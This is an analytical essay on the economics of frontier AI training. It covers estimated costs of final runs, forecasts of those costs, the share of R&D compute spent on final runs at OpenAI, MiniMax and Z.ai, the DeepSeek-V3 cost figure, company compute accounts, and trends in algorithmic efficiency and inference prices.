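Compute grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, while the amortised cost grew about 250-fold. The remaining factor of about 6.5 came from getting more compute per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 75% of the growth in compute, about the same share as the general trends in cost and price-performance imply.

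The cost of the most expensive run has risen in jumps. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, cost $4 million in December 2019, twice as much as GPT-3 cost the following year. In late 2022 the record was still only $5 million, set by GPT-3.5. Four months later, GPT-4 cost eight times as much. Meta's Llama 3.1 raised the record slightly, to $50 million, in July 2024, and a year later Grok 4 cost about ten times as much.

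The table probably overstates the last jump because it omits models whose developers disclosed too little, such as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all the final training runs that led to released models, including GPT-4.5's. That model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would fill much of the gap between Llama 3.1 and Grok 4.

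Older entries can also change a good deal. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at $600,000, for example, far below Carey's 2018 estimate.

### What did the 2026 models cost?

No frontier model released in 2026 has a published estimate of its training cost. Epoch AI's table of large-scale models ends with Grok 4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's model database, and by July 2026 the record was still only about ten times the cost of training GPT-4.

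Other models may have cost more than $100 million to train, though far less than the record. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* notes that several entries in Epoch AI's data had passed that level within a year, not counting experiments. But for recent closed models, outsiders mostly lack the data to do the calculation Epoch AI did for Grok 4.

If the record cost had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from July 2025, the most expensive run by December 2026 would have cost about $1.7 billion. At 3.5-fold a year, it would have cost $2.9 billion. These are extrapolations, not estimates for any actual model. Commentators also guess at the compute of particular models, but costs calculated from those guesses and an assumed price are not measurements.

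Company accounts show what developers could have afforded to spend on a training run. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. A run costing $1 billion or even $2 billion would have fitted within that budget, but the filing does not disclose how much went to any one model, and most of the money may have paid for experiments.

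### Why costs grow 2.4-fold or 3.5-fold a year

Cottier and colleagues found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while Epoch AI's dashboard gives a rate of 3.5-fold a year. Costs double about every nine and a half months at the first rate and in under seven months at the second. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million in mid-2025, they would reach about $25 billion by the start of 2030 at the slower rate and about $140 billion at the faster one.

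The two rates describe different models and periods. Cottier and colleagues used 41 models released by the end of 2023, including image classifiers and game-playing systems as well as language models. Each was among the ten most compute-intensive models of any kind when it was released. The dashboard's rate covers only frontier language models since 2020, a period in which developers were scaling them up especially fast.

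| Models | Period | Yearly growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25 "large-scale" systems | 2015–2022 | 1.6-fold |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2016–2023 | 2.4-fold |
| Top ten, without models trained on TPUs | 2016–2023 | about 3-fold |
| 124 notable systems of all sizes | 2009–2022 | 3.1-fold |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 3.5-fold |

The slowest and second-fastest rates come from the same study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). It attributes the slow growth among large-scale systems mainly to a few early ones, such as AlphaGo Zero, that used extraordinary amounts of compute for their time. High costs early in a period flatten the trend line. The study also notes that the two rates can't both continue for long, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the largest ones.

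Google's chips have a similar effect in the later data. Cottier and colleagues valued Google's TPUs near their cost of production, which makes its models look cheap. Excluding those models raises the growth rate to about threefold a year. That rate may better reflect how fast costs are rising for developers that buy Nvidia's chips, though it comes from only 22 models.

Even in the short table of individual models, the growth rate depends on the starting date. The amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year from GNMT in 2016 to Grok 4 in 2025, but nearly threefold a year from GPT-3 in 2020. The recent trend of 3 to 3.5-fold a year seems more relevant for forecasting the next few language models, although costs have not grown that fast throughout the deep-learning era.

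### How forecasts of single runs have fared

In August 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", according to Meyer. In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that current models cost around $100 million, give or take a factor of two or three. He said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that costs would move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, The Decoder reported. Soon afterwards, according to ITPro, he predicted that costs would reach $10 billion and then $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027".

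Published estimates are well below this. All of OpenAI's final runs for released models in 2024 together cost about half of the $1 billion that Amodei expected for one. The largest known run of 2025, Grok 4, cost about a twentieth of $10 billion. Anthropic also cannot have spent $10 billion on a run in the first half of 2026, because its accounts show that it spent less than that on all its computing.

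Amodei may have known of runs that developers never disclosed, so his prediction for 2024 could have been right for an unreleased model. The forecasts also look more accurate if they are compared with the purchase price of the hardware. GPT-4's hardware had already cost $800 million in 2022. The 200,000 GPUs that xAI used for Grok 4 would have cost $6 billion at $30,000 per installed chip, the price for the older A100. But Amodei was talking about the cost of training a model, and Cottier and colleagues took his billion-dollar figure to mean an amortised cost. By that measure, the forecasts were too early.

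One reason is that developers became less sure that much larger pre-training runs were worth the money. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes reports in late 2024 that larger pre-training runs no longer brought sufficient returns. GPT-4.5 then disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI told the site that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Amodei's forecasts had in effect assumed that developers would spend as much as they could on single runs, regardless of the results.

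A more cautious forecast came much closer. In January 2023, before the release of GPT-4, Epoch AI predicted in its study of dollar costs that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. The estimate for Grok 4 is only about 30% higher. This accuracy came more from judgement than from the fitted trends. The costliest system in the study was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million, and extending the faster trend from there gives only about $100 million by mid-2025. The trend for large-scale systems gives $80 million by 2030, a level that Grok 4 passed more than four years early.

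Cottier and colleagues' own forecast is due about now. They started from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and applied 2.4-fold annual growth for 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Under one projection, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The same trend implied about $305 million for July 2025, so Grok 4 cost well above the trend. If the record cost has kept growing at the projected rate since then, it passed $1 billion around the spring of 2026. With less than a month left before 2027, however, the highest published estimate is still about half the projected $1 billion, and developers have not released the figures that would show whether a costlier run has already taken place.

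## How much of a developer's spending goes into the final run?

At the three companies where outsiders have been able to work out the share, final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of spending on R&D compute, meaning all the computing a developer uses to build its models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Even an accurate price for a final run therefore covers only a small part of the cost of developing the model.

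### How outsiders worked out the share

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
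| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Total R&D compute spending was thus 4.4 to 10.4 times the cost of the final runs. When Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing GPT-4, they assumed the whole project used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. The two ratios differ partly because Cottier and colleagues counted the work behind one model, while a company's yearly total also includes basic research and unsuccessful projects. Their assumption may also be too low for newer models.

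Epoch AI based OpenAI's total on press reports about documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. The documents reportedly put training compute at $3 billion for the year and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, in which case OpenAI would have spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If it meant three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion and final runs would make up 8% of it. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of the year.

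Most of OpenAI's $480 million went on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Combining the lowest values gives $130 million, and combining the highest gives $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, so it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs took a minority of it.

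MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their R&D compute spending to do so. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, because developers pay for most of the work before a release. For MiniMax, they compared spending in the year to September 2025 with the models released in calendar year 2025. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

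The article then converts each model's estimated FLOP into dollars, based on an H800 running at 15–35% of its top speed in pre-training and costing $1.50 to $3 an hour. A pre-training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.6 million in the middle of those ranges, and from $1.2 million to $5.6 million at the extremes. For RL, the main text gives 5–20% of top speed but the appendix gives 1–10%, which would roughly triple the estimated cost of that stage.

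Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of these values to see how much the result could vary. In each draw, they applied the same chip speed and price to all of a company's models, since market conditions would affect them all alike. This keeps the intervals wide because errors on different models don't cancel out.

MiniMax has the highest and least certain share. Its video generator, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, or 4% to 36% of the company's R&D compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million and the other models matched their central estimates, final runs would account for nearly half of R&D compute.

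The totals may also be too low. Epoch AI elsewhere puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for a full year. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax's share is lower than 22.6%. Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from other companies, not its own hardware, so its share may also be somewhat too high.

### What the rest of the money buys

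No developer publishes a breakdown of the remaining 77–90%, but Denain and Wu describe the main uses. Developers run experiments at several scales before the final run. They try an idea on a small model first because a failure there costs little. But an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they repeat the promising experiments with more compute. The last of these, which Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", prepare for the final run and can be large.

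Published research gives a sense of how much experimentation model development takes. Hoffmann and colleagues needed more than 400 training runs to decide how to train one model, Chinchilla, and Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours to compare reinforcement learning methods. A frontier developer has many such questions to answer, and must answer some of them again as its models grow.

Developers also use existing models to write training material for new ones, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Generating this synthetic data takes computing power, as does training models that developers decide not to release.

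Some of the money buys no useful arithmetic at all. Chips stand idle between experiments, jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs, while in a final run the developer tries to keep every chip busy. The final run's share of the FLOP is therefore probably larger than its share of the spending. Suppose a final run takes 10% of the budget and keeps its chips at 30% of top speed, while everything else runs at 15%. The final run then does

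0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 18%

of the arithmetic. That is still a minority, but nearly twice the share that the accounts suggest.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

The best-known case of confusing the cost of a final run with a development budget is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports a training cost of $5.576 million and results comparable to those of leading closed models such as GPT-4o.

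The sum behind this figure is short. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price for an H800 chip. DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s that it describes as its own. Cottier and colleagues estimated a cost of $30,000 per installed chip for the older A100. At that price, such a cluster would cost about $61 million to buy, 11 times the reported training cost.

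The figure is believable as the price of a final run. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Finishing in 2.664 million GPU-hours required each chip to reach about 35% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. This is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for the H800, but DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to estimate 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported.

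In the same paragraph of its report, DeepSeek says that the costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it mattered.) The report also describes earlier work that V3 drew on. DeepSeek had tested two of its main cost-saving designs in the previous model, DeepSeek-V2. It also taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the output of a model from its R1 series, so the $10,000 it assigned to post-training does not include the cost of building that R1-series model. The total also excludes salaries.

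DeepSeek has not published its R&D compute spending. If V3's final run took the same share of that spending as the final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because those shares are based on all of a company's R&D compute spending in a year, not the spending on one model.

OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 was about 900 times the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3's training run, but that compares a year of research with a single run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) instead compares DeepSeek-V3 with one training run, that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose performance was comparable or worse. The Llama run took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek-V3 needed. DeepSeek's methods deserve much of the credit for this large saving.

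Comparisons with GPT-4 are harder to judge. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, calls DeepSeek-V3 much more cost-efficient than GPT-4, whose training it puts at $50–100 million. The estimate of $78 million for renting GPT-4's chips falls in that range and, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, covers only the final run, so the comparison is reasonable in that respect. But Sam Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million may have included the whole project, so it may not be comparable with DeepSeek's. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 more than two years earlier, on older chips.

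### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on computing

Company accounts avoid this problem because they include every run, whether or not it led to a product. Anthropic had to disclose its accounts to sell shares to the public, and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Its compute and infrastructure costs cover the chips, data centres and power for both training models and running them for customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

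| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | no figure |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | about $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | about $17 billion (implied) |
| 2026 | $18.9 billion by the end of September | about $50 billion planned for the year |

Anthropic's 2023 figure comes from Epoch AI. The 2025 figure appears in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which describes it as a threefold rise on 2024 and more than half of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, nearly five times as much as in the same quarter of 2025.

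The third-quarter jump in spending overstates the growth in computing. About $5 billion of the total went to capacity under short-term commitments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic wrote in the filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, but gave no percentage (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). If short-term capacity costs one and a half times as much, for example, the $5 billion bought only as much as $3.3 billion would have under the longer contracts.

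Of the $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, these uses took about half of the total, $1.20 billion out of $2.33 billion.

These shares are less certain than they look. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for all purposes and does not disclose how it decides the split. Internal use also includes staff using Claude in their daily work, which is not research in the usual sense. Customer demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, so serving customers might have taken a larger share with more chips.

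The same accounts help estimate the missing prices of the 2026 models. If Anthropic's final runs took 10–23% of the $5.93 billion, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, its final runs in the first half of 2026 cost about $0.6–1.3 billion in total. That would be less than it spent on serving customers, so Ord's statement that frontier developers spend more on running their models than on training them would hold for Anthropic if training means only final runs, but not if it means everything the company does to build models.

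OpenAI has published no such accounts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in court in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year, which would put the 2025 figure at about $17 billion. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after using about three-quarters of it for R&D in 2024. The R&D share therefore fell at OpenAI while it rose at Anthropic, though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute still grew.

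The two companies' bills are not quite comparable. Both sell their models directly and through cloud companies. Anthropic pays for the computing behind the cloud sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. When a customer used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud in 2025, Microsoft bore the cost of the chips. OpenAI's lead in computing that year was therefore larger than the table suggests.

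### Is R&D compute a better measure of what progress costs?

The cost of the final run is probably a poor measure of what it costs to advance the frontier. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute in its final run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that developing it probably took more compute overall once experiments are included. Someone who tracked only final runs would have concluded that advancing the frontier had become cheaper. Epoch AI put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had moved effort from pre-training to post-training, where much of the cost lay in finding out what worked.

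The price of the final run is more useful for estimating how cheaply someone else could repeat the result. A developer that already knows the right method can skip many of the experiments. Sometimes it helps just to know that a result is possible. A developer can also learn from papers and rumours, or train on the output of a leading model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. In the extreme case, a follower would pay for little beyond the final run.

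If followers save this much, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of 23% compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai's 12% is close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide margins of error for each. Both Chinese companies still spent several times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, so copying evidently did not remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI adds that developers with a lot of compute can also copy ideas from those with little.

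R&D compute spending also has limits as a measure. It leaves out researchers' pay, which is substantial at MiniMax and Z.ai. Staff of all kinds made up 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half, compared with 45% and 59% for R&D compute. R&D compute also can't be assigned to one model, because an experiment this year may improve several later models or none. Because it is measured in money, it rises when chips become scarce, even if the amount of research stays the same. Researchers can often avoid that problem for final runs by estimating the FLOP directly, but they have no such count for experiments.

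The low share of final runs also matters for forecasts of their size, because it lets the largest run grow faster than R&D spending for a while. A developer that spends a tenth of its R&D compute budget on final runs could triple their cost without raising the total, by cutting everything else from 90% to 70% of the budget. This would cut its other R&D computing by more than a fifth, including experiments that might have made the larger run worth its cost.

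## Why does the frontier cost more while a given ability gets cheaper?

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-4's, falls by a large factor every year, while the cost of training the best model of the day has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Frontier training keeps getting more expensive because developers mostly use the savings to train better models, and then add more money.

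### How much cheaper it gets to train the same model

Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time, partly because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and partly because developers find methods that need less computation. Researchers call the second effect progress in algorithmic efficiency.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, with 44 times less compute. Moore's law would have cut the cost about 11-fold over the same period. They also cited an earlier survey of fields such as chess programs and physics simulations, where the gains from better algorithms had typically been 50–100% as large as those from better hardware.

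Epoch AI's usual figure is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. This comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The models' performance varied too much to compare their training compute directly, so the researchers fitted a scaling formula in which each parameter and each training token counts for more in every later year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months, a 2.83-fold fall each year. In total, they estimated that pre-training had become about 22,000 times as efficient.

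Other methods give very different answers. One critic argued in 2025 that the 22,000 might be about ten times too high, because later models also used more compute and the fit may attribute some of that compute's effect to better methods. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher rate among developers who are catching up to results others have already reached. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* places models on a common scale of ability and tracks how much compute it takes to reach the same point.

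If the threefold figure is right, and computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold each year, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about 4.5-fold a year. A result that costs $100 million now would cost about $22 million in a year.

### Why large developers gain more from better methods

Not every developer gets that discount. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the measured gain appears only in large training runs. If an old method uses compute C and a new one needs C/f(C) to match its result, the gain is f(C). Forecasters usually assume that this gain is the same at every scale.

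The researchers first took a small transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and removed improvements from it one at a time. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, brought the total to only about 76, far below 22,000.

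They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a much larger gain.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
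|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes, whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the total gain may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law.

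These large numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a small error in the slope of either line would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than transformers. The estimate still leaves a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000 unexplained, and it stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the qualitative point that progress has largely favoured large scales, and models an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough training compute to exploit it.

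The result also means that the "threefold a year" figure depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains the same modern design with more compute every year. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Rising budgets may therefore account for some of what forecasters count as progress in algorithms. If so, a developer that stopped raising its budget would also see its efficiency improve more slowly.

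### The price of an answer

Most customers pay to run a model rather than train one, and the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen faster than the cost of training. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is 13-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, they found the cheapest model that reached it at each date, counting every token the model used as well as the price per token.

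One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, has multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for four hundredths of a cent, a fall of about 725-fold. (The score discounts lucky guesses, so 75% means 81.25% of answers correct, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains.)

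This fall is in the cost of running a model, not of training one. Better chips account for only about a sixth of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest probably comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones. Developers can train a small model longer than they would if they only wanted to minimize training cost, or train it on a larger model's output (distillation). Software that generates text with less computation also helps.

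Part of the fall in price may have nothing to do with technology. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the price of an answer can fall faster than the cost of producing it, since competition can also reduce the seller's profit. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, which makes the technology look cheaper than it is. Developers may also train their models to do well on well-known tests, and real users do not switch to the cheapest model every few weeks.

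The rate also varies by task, with game puzzles at the low end (7- to 10-fold a year) and mathematics at the high end (16- to 19-fold). Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another. The 13-fold figure is best read as a rough average over three years.

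The price of an AI answer is still falling much faster than the price of computing did from 1940 to 2001. In the series that Emberson and Roodman used for comparison, the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 each year over that period. At those rates, the price of an AI answer falls about as much in one year as the price of computing did in six.

As computing got cheaper under Moore's law, buyers could get a better computer for the same money or an equal one for less, while the industry spread its own rising costs over enormous numbers of chips. People who buy answers from an AI model are in much the same position as those buyers. But the developer has to pay for a new and larger training run whenever it wants to advance the frontier.

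### Why developers don't keep the savings

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on a training run two years ago. With threefold yearly gains in efficiency and 1.49-fold gains in price-performance, each dollar now goes

3² × 1.49² ≈ 20 times as far.

The developer could train an equally good model for less money, train a better one on the same budget, or raise its budget 3.5-fold a year, the rate at which frontier budgets have grown. The table compares these choices, with compute adjusted for better methods. The last column uses the re-fitted scaling formula, in which reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.178.

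| Choice | Cost of the new run | Adjusted compute, compared with the old run | Reducible loss, compared with the old run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the old model | $5 million | the same | 100% |
| Keep the budget | $100 million | 20 times | 59% |
| Follow the frontier trend | $1.2 billion | 245 times | 38% |

Matching the old model saves $95 million, but the resulting product has lost most of its value. If the price of answers of that quality falls 13-fold a year, after two years customers pay 1/169 as much for them. Spending $100 million again is better and, as with Moore's law, buys more for the same money. But any rival with $100 million can do the same, so a developer that wants to be ahead has to spend more.

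Better methods also raise the amount that is worth spending. Say that a budget of B dollars buys eB units of adjusted compute, and that revenue grows as this amount to the power v:

revenue = k × (eB)^v

When v is between 0 and 1, returns diminish and the most profitable budget is proportional to e^(v/(1 − v)), so it rises whenever e does. A 20-fold gain in e raises this budget 20-fold if v is 0.5, but only roughly doubles it if v is 0.2. The developer would do better to spend less on the same ability only if customers have no use for a better model, for instance if they want it to sort routine emails and the old one already does this well.

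Users also respond to lower prices by using more. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that they used more than 25 times as many tokens in September 2026 as a year earlier, while capable models became cheaper. The article compares this to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal.

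### Does heavy spending buy a lasting lead?

A developer that spends $1.2 billion instead of $100 million will want the advantage to last. The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that size still gives much of an advantage. Hooker asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), an essay by Hooker, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones.

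*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on the essay, repeats some of its examples. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found the same pattern in two years of entries on a public leaderboard of open models. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and that their record on practical tasks is "murky or inconsistent".

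Hooker's examples of small models beating larger ones are good evidence that a given ability gets cheaper, but weaker evidence against large budgets. In each pair the small model is also the newer one, so it benefited from better methods. A smaller model also doesn't always take less compute to train. Chinchilla used the same training compute as a model four times its size, and beat it. Showing that large runs are no longer worthwhile would require comparing a large and a small run of the same date that used equally good methods. The examples do show that a large budget can't make up for outdated methods for long.

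*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from diminishing returns. In its model, a leading developer raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, while a small rival spends $1,000 on every run. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold a year. The gap in loss between them first widens and then narrows, because the leader has less and less reducible loss left. With these growth rates, the gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years, the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as its rival, but the gap is only 0.09.

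In the same model, however, the rival falls further behind when the gap is measured in time. After ten years it reaches the level the leader had reached after a little over five, and after twenty years the level the leader had reached after a little over ten. Whether the two converge in practice therefore depends on how much the last small differences in loss matter. The three researchers think these differences matter little for most abilities, but they make exceptions. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things that human text doesn't contain. In a contest, such as a game or possibly a cyber-attack, a slightly better player may win most of the time.

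The convergence model also assumes that better methods help a $1,000 run as much as a huge one. Experiments on scale by Gundlach and colleagues, published four months later, suggest that they help the small run less. If the small developer's methods improved only 1.4-fold a year, about as fast as chips do, the gap after ten years would be 0.29 instead of 0.09.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more direct test. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several performance measures. The leading models also had similar scores in September 2026. On an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61, according to Tom's Hardware. Kimi K3, from a Chinese developer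 known for open-weight models, could score above 60.

Some followers copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' output, so a short lag doesn't mean that followers could have reached the same ability without the leaders. Cheap models might therefore improve more slowly if the leaders stopped paying for expensive ones.

Frontier developers can also profit as a given ability gets cheaper. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are a smaller threat to these developers than they seem, because the developers' own models also keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Both models in the GPQA Diamond example came from OpenAI, so a customer who wants last year's ability at a low price may have no reason to switch developers.

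Being first also seems to be worth money, though not for long. Emberson and Roodman found that the price of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter at first, but only 32% a quarter two years later. If the initial rate held for a year, the price would fall nearly 99%. The first company to reach a new level may be able to charge extra until others catch up, though they did not test this explanation. In *The price of AI is crashing*, Tom's Hardware concludes that large profits are hard to imagine when an advantage may be so brief.

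Yet many customers pay for the best model even when a cheaper one is nearly as good. Mid-tier models offered about 90% of the flagships' ability at a sixth of the cost in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, up from $3.14 for its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic's revenue nevertheless rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of the year. Some of that revenue came from its cheaper models, but the growth suggests that customers value even a small lead in ability.

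The last 10% can matter a lot in long tasks, where one wrong step can ruin the result. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* found that a large developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

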